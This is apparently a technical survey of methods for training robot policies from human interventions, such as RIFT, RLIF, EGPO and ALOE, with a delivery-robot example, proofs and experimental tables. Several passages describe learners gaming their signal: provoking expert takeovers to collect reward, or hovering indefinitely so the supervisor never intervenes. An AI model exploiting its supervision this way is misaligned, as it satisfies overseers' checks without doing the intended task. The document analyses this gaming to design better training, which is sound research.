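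In practice, ω is never zero, so the learner balances avoiding interventions against satisfying the regulariser. For the delivery robot, the entropy bonus makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−φ/ω), and the prior-based penalty makes it proportional to π₀ exp(−φ/ω). Before training, both priors have a stop rate of 0.30. The prior that mostly delivers has a true reward of 0.75, and the one that mostly waits has 0.25.

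| Weight ω | Stop rate, entropy | Stop rate, either prior | True reward, entropy | True reward, prior mostly delivers | True reward, prior mostly waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.500 | 0.757 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.136 | 0.500 | 0.809 | 0.191 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.143 |

At ω = 10, the entropy bonus raises the stop rate from 0.30 to about 0.311, because it pulls all three probabilities towards a third and fast delivery was slightly less likely than that under the prior. The problem grows as the prior improves. For example, a robot that delivers fast only 1% of the time would get worse with any entropy weight above about 0.26. The prior-based penalty lowers the stop rate at every weight in the table.

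A regulariser can select a single policy only if it leaves no ties. A *strictly convex* regulariser leaves none, because a mixture of two different occupancy measures always has a lower Ψ than the same mixture of their Ψ values. Two policies with different occupancy measures therefore cannot tie for the best score, since the average of their occupancy measures would score better than both.

The KL penalty is strictly convex, but the proof of this by Pronovost and colleagues contains an error. They split the penalty into three sums, one of which is −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the total share of time in state s. They call this sum convex because x log x is convex, but the minus sign makes it concave.

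The *log-sum inequality* repairs the proof. For positive numbers,

(x₁ + x₂) log((x₁ + x₂)/(y₁ + y₂)) ≤ x₁ log(x₁/y₁) + x₂ log(x₂/y₂),

with equality only if x₁/y₁ = x₂/y₂. To mix occupancy measures d₁ and d₂ with weights λ and 1 − λ, set x₁ = λd₁(s, a), y₁ = λd₁(s), x₂ = (1 − λ)d₂(s, a) and y₂ = (1 − λ)d₂(s). Adding up the inequality over all states and actions shows that the part of the penalty without π₀ is convex. The part with log π₀ is linear, so the whole penalty is convex too. Equality would require the two policies to choose alike in every state that both of them visit. Since both begin from the same starting states, they would then visit the same states equally often, and d₁ and d₂ would be identical. For two different occupancy measures, the inequality is therefore strict.

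### Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning

Pronovost and colleagues turn the prior-based penalty into a training method, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT). It looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ(−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω D_KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)))],

where the sum runs over all time steps.

The method has to add a penalty to π₀'s original reward, which may be unknown because π₀ often comes from behaviour cloning. It does this with *residual Q-learning*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Residual Q-learning treats π₀ as the best policy for the reward ω log π₀(a | s) plus an entropy bonus of weight ω. Any policy that gives every action some probability is the best policy for a reward built from it in this way. With this reward and bonus, a policy's score is −ω times its divergence from π₀, so π₀ has the highest possible score, zero. The learner then has to estimate only how the intervention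 penalty changes the value of each action.

1. Train π₀ and start the new policy as a copy of it.
2. Run the new policy under supervision. Record each state, action and next state, with a reward of −1 if a stop followed and 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a residual value Q_R(s, a) to the target −e + γω log Σ π₀(a′ | s′) exp(Q_R(s′, a′)/ω), where the sum is over the actions a′ in the next state.
4. Make π(a | s) proportional to π₀(a | s) exp(Q_R(s, a)/ω).
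5. Deploy the new policy and repeat until its performance is acceptable.

The logarithm in step 3 gives a kind of average of Q_R over what the robot might do next. If ω is very large, this value is close to the ordinary average under π₀, as though the robot would carry on as before. If ω is very small, it is close to the highest Q_R in that state, as though the robot would avoid interventions as well as it could.

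In step 4, the delivery robot's probability of delivering fast shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/ω) relative to the other two actions, because everything after the decision is the same for all three. If the robot could also take the ramp to the yard, Q_R for taking the ramp would include the penalty for the later stop in the yard. The robot would then take the ramp less often, even though the supervisor never stops it on the ramp.

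The penalty's effect depends on which policy serves as the anchor. The objective uses π₀ throughout, but the printed algorithm passes the current policy into each update. Read literally, the algorithm would move the anchor every round, so the penalty would gradually stop keeping the delivery robot's policy close to π₀. Ten rounds at ω = 10 would reduce the robot's fast deliveries as much as one round at ω = 1.

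For continuous actions, Pronovost and colleagues had to replace the prior's actual probabilities. Their software draws an action from a bell curve and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, which can pile up probability near the two ends. A learner that maximises log π₀ then drifts towards extreme actions. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, this ruined the policy even without an intervention penalty. The replacement was a narrow bell curve around the prior's usual action, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ω = 0.001, the penalty becomes 0.2 times the squared distance from the usual action. A constant departure of 0.1 on one control adds a penalty of 0.002 per step, or 0.2 over a whole run with γ = 0.99, compared with 1 for an immediate stop.

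This substitution made training much more stable, but it discards some of the information in the prior. A cloned policy may be more certain in some states than in others, but the narrow curve constrains the new policy equally tightly in every state. A single curve also cannot represent both routes if the demonstrators went left around an obstacle half the time and right half the time.

They also froze the policy for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million training steps in Lunar Lander, so that the critic could settle before it affected the policy. The weight ω needed less careful tuning, since performance was close to its best for values that differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

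### What RIFT guarantees

RIFT's exact solution never has a higher intervention rate than π₀. Call that solution d_opt and the prior's occupancy measure d₀. Since d_opt minimises the objective,

I(d_opt) + ωΨ(d_opt) ≤ I(d₀) + ωΨ(d₀).

The penalty Ψ is lowest at d₀, so Ψ(d_opt) cannot be smaller than Ψ(d₀). I(d_opt) therefore cannot be larger than I(d₀).

The intervention rate falls strictly unless π₀ is already on the minimal-intervention face. The printed proof relies on the penalty being continuous, which is not quite enough, because a penalty with a sharp point at π₀ could cancel the benefit of every small change and leave the policy unchanged. The KL penalty avoids this problem because its slope at π₀ is zero. If the delivery robot shifts 0.01 of its probability from fast to careful delivery, the stop rate falls by 0.01, while the penalty rises by only about 0.0025 even at ω = 10.

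This guarantee (Lemma 2) covers interventions but not task performance. With the prior that mostly waits, RIFT cuts the stop rate from 0.30 to almost zero but also lowers the true reward from 0.25 to about 0.143. Fast delivery got parcels to the offices, even though the supervisor disliked it, and the robot replaces most of it with waiting. In this example, removing fast delivery raises the true reward only if the prior delivers carefully more often than it waits.

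The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the supervisor's standards stay the same. A neural network policy trained on limited data can still cause more interventions than its prior.

### No selector works for every task

A selector that has no information about the true reward can always be wrong. Pronovost and colleagues prove this in a few steps.

1. Suppose the minimal-intervention face contains at least two occupancy measures, and the selector picks one of them, d_f.
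2. Take any other point d′ on the face. There must be some state and action on which d′ and d_f spend different shares of time.
3. If d′ spends more time there, let the true reward be 1 for that state and action and 0 for everything else. If d′ spends less time there, let the reward be −1 instead of 1.
4. Under that reward, d′ has a higher return than d_f, so the selector has not picked the best policy.

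The selector that delivers carefully 85.7% of the time falls 0.143 short of the best true reward in the building that needs parcels, and 0.857 short in the building where the robot should stand by for emergencies. Always taking the better action beats a random mixture like this one, unless careful delivery and waiting are equally good.

If engineers switch off the randomness after training, the robot always takes its most probable action. It always delivers carefully with the first prior and always waits with the second, so the true rewards of 0.857 and 0.143 become 1 and 0. Pronovost and colleagues also evaluate their policies without randomness, so the success rates can be better or worse than those of the random policies in the theory.

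The proof needs only one unfavourable reward for each selector, and that reward may be one nobody would ever want, so the proof doesn't show that all selectors are equally good in practice. For example, a policy cloned from people delivering parcels will usually be a better guide to that task than an entropy bonus.

Pronovost and colleagues also bound how much reward the learner can lose by relying on the prior. If log π₀ differs from the true reward by at most ε for every feasible action, the selected policy's average reward per step is at most 2ε + log |A| below that of the best intervention-free policy, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound is too loose to be useful for the delivery robot. The robot's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1, but with three actions log |A| alone is about 1.10. The bound does show that the shortfall depends on how well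 the prior ranks the actions that the supervisor would allow.

Pronovost and colleagues tested the prediction that a prior without task information does not help. They trained a prior from scratch on only the intervention signal, with an entropy bonus. It succeeded at the task nearly 50% of the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully change that rate. Similarly, if the delivery robot's prior were trained only on stops, with an entropy bonus, it would choose careful delivery and waiting equally often, and RIFT would keep that ratio.

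The result agrees with the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. A prior trained on interventions may already avoid nearly all of them, and RIFT leaves such a prior unchanged even if it contains plenty of task information. A more demanding test would use a prior that still causes many interventions but has no information about the task. RIFT should then reduce the interventions without making the remaining behaviour more purposeful.

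### Adding a task reward

The most direct selector is a reward for the task itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car with such a reward and a limit on interventions. Their method, EGPO, uses a "guardian" that contains an expert driving policy. The guardian takes over whenever the expert would have been very unlikely to choose the car's action. The car maximises its expected task return, subject to

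E[Σ γᵗc_t] ≤ C,

where c_t is 1 if the guardian takes over at step t and 0 otherwise, and C is the limit.

The limit is there because the car could otherwise earn a high reward by driving dangerously and letting the expert take over, as Peng and colleagues explain, much like the agent in the preliminary experiment for PVP. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor responds to every fast delivery by taking over and delivering the parcel carefully. The robot then receives a reward of 1 whether it delivers carefully itself or provokes a takeover. This makes waiting unattractive, but the robot can still earn the reward without learning to deliver parcels.

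EGPO enforces the limit C by applying a penalty λ to each takeover. The penalty rises when the car exceeds C and falls when the car is below it. Simple adjustments overshot and made training unstable, so Peng and colleagues used a PID controller, which also reacts to the accumulated error and to how fast the error changes. With a penalty of 0.2, provoking a takeover would be worth 0.8 to the delivery robot, and delivering carefully would still be worth 1. A car that stays within C has no further incentive to reduce takeovers, so the choice of C matters if the expert drives better than the car.

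Peng and colleagues report that EGPO was safer than the methods they compared it with, during and after training, and needed much less experience. EGPO requires a reward function that someone has to write and an expert policy that can already drive well. Because the guardian was a program, the experiment does not show how well the method would work with a human supervisor's judgement and reaction time.

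*UniIntervene++* also penalizes the use of help, although most of the help is automated. A scheduler gives control of a robot arm to a learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, or a program written for the task. The scheduler's reward is the task return minus penalties for using either kind of help and for taking a long time. The method also sometimes makes the learned policy work alone, because success with help is weak evidence of what the policy can do without it.

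Across five tasks, the arm succeeded 89.67% of the time, and the human intervention rate during training was 0.77%. The system needs a successful demonstration, estimates of where the objects are, and a program for each task. Of the two earlier methods in the same comparison, AutoSERL had a lower human intervention rate during training than HIL-SERL (14.29% against 54.03%) but also a lower final success rate (73.67% against 83.67%).

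### Success labels and corrections

A full reward function is often hard to write for a real robot, but a person can usually tell whether the robot has finished the task. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the outcome of each attempt and uses these labels, together with human corrections, to fine-tune a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

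In ALOE, a person watches each attempt and takes over if the robot is about to drop or damage something. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the person returns the scene to the point of failure and shows how to complete the task. ALOE trains a critic on this data to predict success for short sequences of actions. It takes the lowest of several estimates, which discourages the policy from trying actions that the data barely cover. ALOE then trains the policy to copy all the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the critic rates above the policy's usual behaviour. The corrections add good actions that the robot might never have tried, and the outcome labels help the critic to recognise them.

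A robot that waits until time runs out gets a failure label, even if nobody intervened. The delivery robot's stop log lacks this information. Collecting these labels requires constant human supervision, with frequent takeovers and resets early on. For one task, packing a phone, each round of data collection continued until there were 50 successful runs.

ALOE had the highest final success rate on all four tasks, with 60 trials for each. It succeeded 58.7% of the time at folding laundry. A version whose critic did not take individual actions as input reached 50.3%. A third version, whose critic also learned from the outcomes of the recorded attempts instead of evaluating the current policy, reached 45.0%. The comparison therefore tests the critic's design, not the benefit of the outcome labels.

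*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections to decide how much the reward should influence the policy. It leaves the vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the model's proposed actions. On three of the four tasks, a person presses a button when the task is complete, which gives a reward of 1. On the fourth, aligning a cloth, BEE computes the reward from camera images.

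A separate model learns how people would correct each proposal and how consistent they are in each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint. BEE then limits the average over all dimensions of

(adjusted action − predicted correction)²/σ²,

where σ is the predicted spread of the corrections in that dimension. A difference of 0.1 contributes 4 if σ = 0.05 but only about 0.44 if σ = 0.15. The policy therefore has to follow people closely where they agree with one another and can look for something better where they don't. Another term keeps it close to the original model's proposal, much as RIFT's simplified penalty does. RIFT's penalty, however, is equally tight in every dimension.

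On a task that involved plugging in a phone charger, the spread of people's corrections differed by a factor of about three between joints. BEE used around 20 episodes of corrections collected in advance and 25 to 70 more for each task. Its average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for RLT, which mixes human and robot actions without modelling how reliable the corrections are. For two of the tasks, these figures cover only the most delicate phase. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are few.

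### Explaining a correction

A supervisor can also say why a correction was necessary. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for vision-language-action models in which a person takes over, fixes the problem and adds a short explanation. They might say, for example, that the robot should keep a mug upright while putting it on a plate. The corrective movement alone doesn't show whether the problem was the mug's angle, its speed or its distance from something else.

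A model that handles images and text turns the explanation into a cost, with a condition for when it applies. In the mug example, tilting might count against the robot only while it is placing the mug. The system then checks against the recording that the cost is higher just before the takeover than during the correction, and that it reaches a trigger level at least once before the takeover. The second check is weak, because the system sets the trigger level to the lowest value found in that same stretch. If either check fails, the model revises the cost.

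When the cost later triggers, the robot samples several candidate movements from its unchanged original policy, predicts their effects and carries out the one with the lowest cost. The original policy still acts as a prior because it supplies most of the candidates. If none of the sampled movements would solve the problem, the explanation cannot help.

The method can learn a lot from a few corrections. With three to six explained corrections per task, real robots completed an average of 61.0% of the task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. In another test, Bahety and colleagues gave one correction about not hitting a coffee machine's steam handle. They then deliberately drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented the collision every time.

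Besides the person's explanation, the system needs to track objects reliably and predict how they will move. It can represent positions and distances but not contact forces, so it could not directly use a complaint that the robot was gripping a cup too hard. If a person stopped the delivery robot once and said "go slower near people, but keep delivering", the instruction would distinguish careful delivery from waiting at the dock. "Too fast" would not, because a robot waiting at the dock also avoids going too fast.

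## When the intervention signal is informative and when it is weak

The supervisor's interventions determine how much the true reward can vary among policies that minimize interventions, and therefore how much the choice of selector matters.

### Measuring informativeness

Write J(d) for the average true reward of an occupancy measure d, which is the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a) over all states and actions. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an intervention strategy is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on its minimal-intervention face,

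Δ = (highest J on the face) − (lowest J on the face).

Interventions are more informative when Δ is smaller. Their Proposition 4 states that if Δ is at most ε, every selector yields a policy within ε of the best one on the face. This follows because a selector always picks a point on the face, and no point there is more than Δ below the best.

For the delivery robot, Δ can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the supervisor.

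| What the supervisor stops | Best true reward on the face | Worst true reward on the face | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deliveries | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast deliveries and every third wait in a row | 1 | About 1/3 | About 2/3 |
| Everything except careful delivery | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast deliveries, and anything the robot does in a jammed lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, careful deliveries occasionally jam the lift, so only waiting avoids every intervention. The interventions are fully informative by this measure, but the only policy they leave, waiting, is useless. A learner can do worse than the best policy overall because that policy is not on the face, or because the selector chose a poor point on the face. Δ limits only the loss from the selector's choice.

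J is linear, so its highest and lowest values on the face occur at corners, which correspond to deterministic policies. Engineers who knew the true reward could therefore find Δ by solving two ordinary reinforcement learning problems on the intervention-constrained process, one maximising the reward and one minimising it. But they could also train the robot directly on that reward.

Intervention logs cannot reveal Δ either, because robots in buildings with different needs can produce the same kind of log.

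Engineers can still get a lower bound on the difference by experiment. They can train several policies that avoid interventions equally well, perhaps with different selectors, and count the parcels each one delivers. If one policy delivers 40 an hour and another delivers 5, the difference across the face is at least 35 an hour. Similar counts would be weaker evidence that the interventions are informative, because the training runs may all have missed the bad policies on the face.

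### A supervisor who tolerates small losses

Pronovost and colleagues mostly simulated a supervisor who judges each action by how much it costs. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. The difference

g(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

is the loss from that one action. The supervisor intervenes whenever g(s, a) is greater than a threshold B and never otherwise. This is close to the value-based supervisor of Luo and colleagues, but it never makes random errors, and it compares the learner with an optimal policy.

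A threshold on single actions limits the total loss only loosely, because many small losses can add up. The bound derived here uses the *performance difference lemma*, a standard identity in reinforcement learning.

1. Q*(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}), so g(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of V*(s_t) − r_t − γV*(s_{t+1}).
2. Multiply this by γᵗ and add it up over all time steps. Each later V* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V*(s₀) and the rewards remain.
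3. The expected value of g(s₀, a₀) + γg(s₁, a₁) + γ²g(s₂, a₂) + … therefore equals the return of the best policy minus the return of the learner's policy.
4. If the supervisor never intervenes, every g in this sum is at most B. The total loss is then at most B + γB + γ²B + … = B/(1 − γ).

Luo and colleagues' guarantee for RLIF contains a term of the same form, δε/(1 − γ), and their proof also sums the losses that the supervisor tolerates at each step.

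This supervisor never intervenes on an optimal policy, so the best policy overall is always on the face. The bound therefore limits both kinds of loss. In terms of average reward per step instead of return, the bound is Δ ≤ B.

With γ = 0.99, the delivery robot's loss relative to careful delivery is 1 if it waits and 0.5 if it delivers fast. Three thresholds show how the bound compares with the actual loss.

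| Threshold B | What the robot can do without being stopped | Largest loss in return | Bound B/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Deliver carefully | 0 | 40 |
| 0.6 | Deliver carefully or fast | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | Anything | 100 | 100 |

The bound is exact in the last row, where the robot can lose exactly B on every decision. In the first row, the bound is far above the actual loss.

For the simulated game Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and set the threshold B to 1, 3 and 5. An intervention-free policy could therefore lose up to 100, 300 or 500 in discounted return. These limits are smaller for a finite run, for example 63, 190 and 317 over 100 steps. An attempt at landing counts as a success if its undiscounted score is at least 200. That score is on a different scale from the discounted losses, but the limits for the higher thresholds probably exclude very few policies.

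Procrastination is one way to lose a lot without crossing the threshold. Suppose a spacecraft hovers for one step in a state worth 90, and ignore fuel use. It receives no reward and stays in the same state, so the step loses 90 − 0.99 × 90 = 0.9, which is too little for any of the three supervisors to intervene. If the craft hovers forever, it loses the whole 90 without ever triggering an intervention.

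### Strict and lenient supervisors in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF in three simulated environments, Lunar Lander, Half Cheetah (a running robot) and Bipedal Walker. They first trained an expert in each environment on the true reward. They used the expert's value estimates to decide when the simulated supervisor intervened, and the expert's demonstrations to train priors of varying quality by behaviour cloning. In the main Lunar Lander comparison, the prior landed successfully about half the time.

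The experiments had no human subjects. A person could hardly have supervised the Lunar Lander training, because watching 2.5 million steps at ten steps a second would take about 69 hours. The supervisor also only stopped the system and never took over. RLIF was run here as the same objective with ω = 0, so it does not learn from corrective actions, which the original version could do. The comparison therefore tests the value of staying close to a prior when the supervisor provides only stops. It does not show how RLIF would perform with a supervisor who also demonstrates recoveries.

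After training, the researchers removed the supervisor and measured how well each policy did the task. They then put the supervisor back and recorded the share of runs with at least one intervention. The second measure is demanding in long, repetitive tasks such as Half Cheetah. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an intervention at each step would still have at least one intervention in about 63% of 1,000-step runs.

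In Lunar Lander, RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at all three thresholds, and its advantage was largest when the supervisor was most lenient. In Half Cheetah, RIFT got more reward than both the prior and RLIF, even when RLIF learned very little from the interventions. The results in Bipedal Walker were similar.

Pronovost and colleagues chose the Lunar Lander thresholds by looking at how well RLIF did, which they used to gauge how much the interventions revealed about the task. RLIF was therefore bound to do worse with the supervisor they labelled less informative. We learn more from RIFT's success with the same supervisor than from this trend in RLIF's results, because the choice of thresholds did not guarantee that success.

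The thresholds are also meaningful only relative to the task's reward scale. A threshold of 5 made interventions weakly informative in Lunar Lander but strongly informative in Half Cheetah, where the lenient supervisor's threshold was 10.

The best weight ω on the prior rose as the interventions became less informative. In Half Cheetah, it was 0.001 for the stricter supervisor and 0.01 for the more lenient one. In theory, any positive weight is enough to break ties between policies with the same intervention rate, but the critic estimates values from limited data, and its errors may hide a very small preference for the prior. A more lenient supervisor also rules out fewer policies, so the choice among them depends more on the prior.

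The prior stops helping if it is weighted too heavily or is a bad one. With a weight of ω = 100, the policy stayed close to the prior and did not improve. With a randomly initialised network as the prior, even ω = 0.001 made the policy worse than RLIF's. RIFT also gained nothing from a prior trained on the interventions themselves, so the prior needs to add information about the task from another source.

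### A supervisor who cares about one thing

The supervisor with threshold B judges every state by the same standard. Real supervisors may be strict near a hazard and relaxed elsewhere. Pronovost and colleagues simulated such a supervisor in Lunar Lander, using simple rules instead of value estimates. They plotted the expert's flights, found combinations of position and speed that the expert never reached, and had the supervisor stop any craft that entered them.

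One rule stopped a craft only if it descended too fast near the ground. The rule is a sensible precaution against crashes, and a person could easily apply it. But hovering, drifting away and landing gently all avoid interventions, because none of them involves a fast descent near the ground.

RLIF learned to avoid the ground. This met the supervisor's only requirement, and nothing in its training objective favored landing. RIFT, trained with the same stops, learned to land. Its prior came from flights that ended on the landing area, so hovering indefinitely would have deviated greatly from that prior. Both methods learned to avoid interventions, so the intervention rate alone would not have shown the difference.

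Other rules concerned the craft's horizontal movement, and under them RIFT sometimes crashed into the ground, as the theory would predict. These rules did not penalise a hard vertical landing, so they gave RIFT no new information about this fault, and it could keep any tendency to crash that it had inherited from the prior. A prior can fill gaps in the supervisor's standards only where the prior behaves well.

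Combining rules may help, because each one removes a different set of bad policies. But if they all prohibit dangerous movement, a craft can satisfy them by hovering carefully in an allowed position and never landing. To exclude hovering, the supervisor would have to intervene when a craft fails to make progress.

### When the supervisor also stops the expert

The argument for using interventions usually assumes that a good policy would not cause any. Pronovost and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by tightening the limit on vertical speed. They compared three versions of the limit. The first did not affect the expert's flights, the second covered some of the states the expert passed through, and the third covered all of them.

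RLIF again avoided the ground under all three rules. RIFT landed, and under the tighter rules it approached the landing area much more slowly, which neither the expert nor the prior had done. Some policies circled back for a second attempt after failing the first.

The expert's way of landing no longer minimized interventions, but slower ways of landing did. RIFT could find them because its penalty allows departures from the prior when they prevent enough interventions. A policy that copied the expert would have kept descending at the forbidden speed.

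Ainsworth and colleagues prove a limit on how much a learner can lose when stops cover places that an expert would visit. In their setting, a stop ends the run with no further reward, and the learner still receives a task reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. If h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in a run, then

J_expert − J_best ≤ H × (sum of h(s) over the forbidden states),

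where J_expert is the expert's expected total reward without the stops and J_best is that of the best policy with them. Suppose H = 100 and there is one forbidden state, which the expert visits in 2% of runs. The learner then loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. If the expert visits that state in every run, the limit is 100 and guarantees nothing.

The limit becomes useless in the situation where RIFT found a slower landing. It depends on how often the supervisor would stop the expert, not on whether there is another good way to do the task. Whether a forbidden region is harmless or disastrous may depend less on its width than on whether the learner can go around it.

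Overly broad stops can even help a learner that has a task reward. In a slippery grid world, Ainsworth and colleagues turned the half of the states that the optimal policy was least likely to visit into emergency stops. Learning became much faster because the agent wasted less time in irrelevant places, and the final policy was only slightly worse. When they turned too many states into stops, they blocked some that the agent needed to reach the goal, and performance fell more sharply. Their agent could use its task reward to look for the best remaining route, whereas RIFT has only the prior to guide it.

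### When a small update helps

The first version of the paper by Pronovost and colleagues includes a condition under which learning from a supervisor's stops moves a policy towards the expert. It measures the distance to the expert by the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the policy's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Their Theorem 5.1 gives the slope of this distance as the reward changes. For a small intervention penalty, the distance falls if

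sum of φ(s, a) × (d_π(s, a) − d_E(s, a)) > 0,

where d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of the current policy and the expert. The sum is simply the policy's intervention rate minus the expert's. A small update therefore brings the policy closer to the expert if the supervisor would interrupt the expert less often.

The supervisor doesn't need to recognise the best action for interventions to be informative. They only need to stop the robot in places it visits more often than the expert does, so even crude rules about position or speed can be useful. Interventions can still work if the supervisor would sometimes interrupt the expert too.

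But getting closer to the expert in this sense does not always improve the true reward. The delivery robot with the prior that mostly waits is a counterexample. If the expert always delivers carefully, the distance is −log of the robot's probability of careful delivery. When training removes the robot's fast deliveries, this probability rises from 0.1 to 0.143 and the distance falls from 2.30 to 1.95, but the true reward falls too. The condition also covers only small updates. Repeated training can move the policy to a part of the face where the interventions provide no further direction.

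### Late stops

Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the supervisor's response by up to 64 steps, which would be 6.4 seconds for the car in earlier examples, at ten decisions a second. RLIF's success rate fell from 0.62 with no delay to 0.02 with the longest delay, while RIFT's stayed at about 0.99.

When an intervention comes many steps after a fault, the system may no longer be in a state that shows what it did. This is a greater problem than the discounting of the penalty. If the intervention always came 64 steps after the fault, a discount factor of 0.99 per step would still leave about half of the penalty (0.99⁶⁴) at the fault.

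Suppose two spacecraft pass through the same state. One descended too fast 64 steps earlier and has since slowed down, while the other was careful throughout. The delayed supervisor stops only the first. Because the critic's only input is the current state, it assigns both craft the same value there, about −0.5 if half of the craft that reach this state had descended too fast. Temporal-difference learning then passes this value back along both approaches, so the critic doesn't learn to rate the careful one higher.

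A learner that remembered the last 64 steps could distinguish the two cases, but it would have to learn about far more combinations. RIFT doesn't need to distinguish them as reliably, because the prior still favors completing the task when the penalties are misleading. If the prior alone was about as good as in the main Lunar Lander comparison, where it succeeded half the time, the late stops must also have helped considerably for RIFT to reach 0.99.

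The simulated delay was constant, although a person's reaction time varies. A varying delay would spread the penalty over many later steps. Engineers could correct a fixed delay by moving each penalty back by that number of steps, but with a varying delay they would have to estimate which step the supervisor had reacted to.

### Missed interventions and false alarms

Let m be the probability that the supervisor misses a step that deserves an intervention, and f the probability of an intervention on a step that doesn't. If these probabilities are the same everywhere, the intervention probability changes from φ to

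f + (1 − f − m)φ.

The shares in an occupancy measure add up to 1, so the errors change the intervention rate from I to f + (1 − f − m)I. If f + m is less than 1, the order of policies by intervention rate stays the same, so the same policies have the lowest rate and the face doesn't change.

Errors that depend on the action, such as accidental stops that happen only when the robot is moving, can change the face. Pronovost and colleagues tested the simpler kind of error and obtained the following success rates.

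| Error probability | RLIF, misses | RIFT, misses | RLIF, false alarms | RIFT, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 ± 0.24 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.20 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
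| 0.99 | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.24 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

The probability of a miss is per faulty step, while the probability of a false alarm is for a whole run as long as a typical successful one. The effect of a miss rate therefore also depends on how long faults last. A supervisor who misses 90% of faulty steps still has an 88% chance of catching a fault that lasts 20 steps.

Misses reduce the average penalty for a faulty step from 1 to 1 − m. For RIFT, this has the same effect on the ideal solution as dividing ω by 1 − m. At m = 0.99, the prior counts 100 times as much relative to the interventions as it would with a perfect supervisor. RIFT performed close to its best across a 10- to 100-fold range of weights, which may explain why it still succeeded 95% of the time.

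RLIF has no prior to fall back on. Its face stays the same in theory, but at m = 0.99 a fault draws a penalty only about once in 100 occurrences, on average. The critic then has to distinguish a very weak signal from its own estimation errors. RLIF's success rate does not fall steadily as misses increase, but it is clearly lower at the highest level of misses than with none.

False alarms limit the data in a different way, because an emergency stop ends the run. Suppose a successful landing takes 250 steps. A false alarm on 1.8% of steps would then interrupt about 99% of attempts, even if the policy flew perfectly. The learner would get data from only about 54 steps of an average attempt, so it could collect many takeoffs and early descents and still learn little about touching down. After a missed intervention, by contrast, the run continues and the data include what happens next.

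This loss of data is probably why false alarms hurt RIFT's performance much more than misses do. Its success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.78 ± 0.07 when false alarms interrupted 98% of otherwise good runs, and to 0.61 ± 0.17 at 99%. Pronovost and colleagues describe its advantage over RLIF as statistically significant even under heavy false alarms. At 99%, however, RLIF scores 0.59 ± 0.24, so the ranges overlap almost completely and show no clear advantage.

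A possible remedy is to let the supervisor cancel a mistaken stop and resume from the same state, so that the learner would still get data from the later parts of the task. The false penalties would remain in the record, but they would not favour one policy over another as long as they were equally likely everywhere.

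## How people actually intervene, and what a falling intervention rate shows

Most of the simulated supervisors in these experiments judge one action at a time. *Q-OIL* compares this assumption with how people behave and finds that they respond to something other than individual actions.

### People respond to stalled progress

Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it trained on three object-handling tasks. They watched through two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

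To analyse the takeovers, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value functions, V* and Q*. The only reward was for completing the task, so V* is roughly γᵈ, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would still need. *Progress*, the change in V* over the last few steps, was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task, and V* had typically levelled off or fallen. The ratio of the chosen action's Q* to the best action's Q* was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, which suggests they were not reacting to single bad actions.

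The ratio could not vary much, because with γ = 0.99 an action that adds two steps still has 98% of the best action's value. A person would hardly notice one such action but might notice ten in a row. The paper describes the participants as intervening when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

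A supervisor who intervenes when a system stops making progress can rule out policies that a threshold on single actions allows. The spacecraft that hovers forever and the delivery robot that waits at the dock would both be caught this way. But the supervisor has to recognize progress and want it. A safety driver who doesn't mind waiting at a junction may not intervene when the car stays there.

### Corrections are often worse than demonstrations

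*Q-OIL* also measures how good the corrections were. It divides the number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. If the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, the average correction would lead to success in about 63. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person took over.

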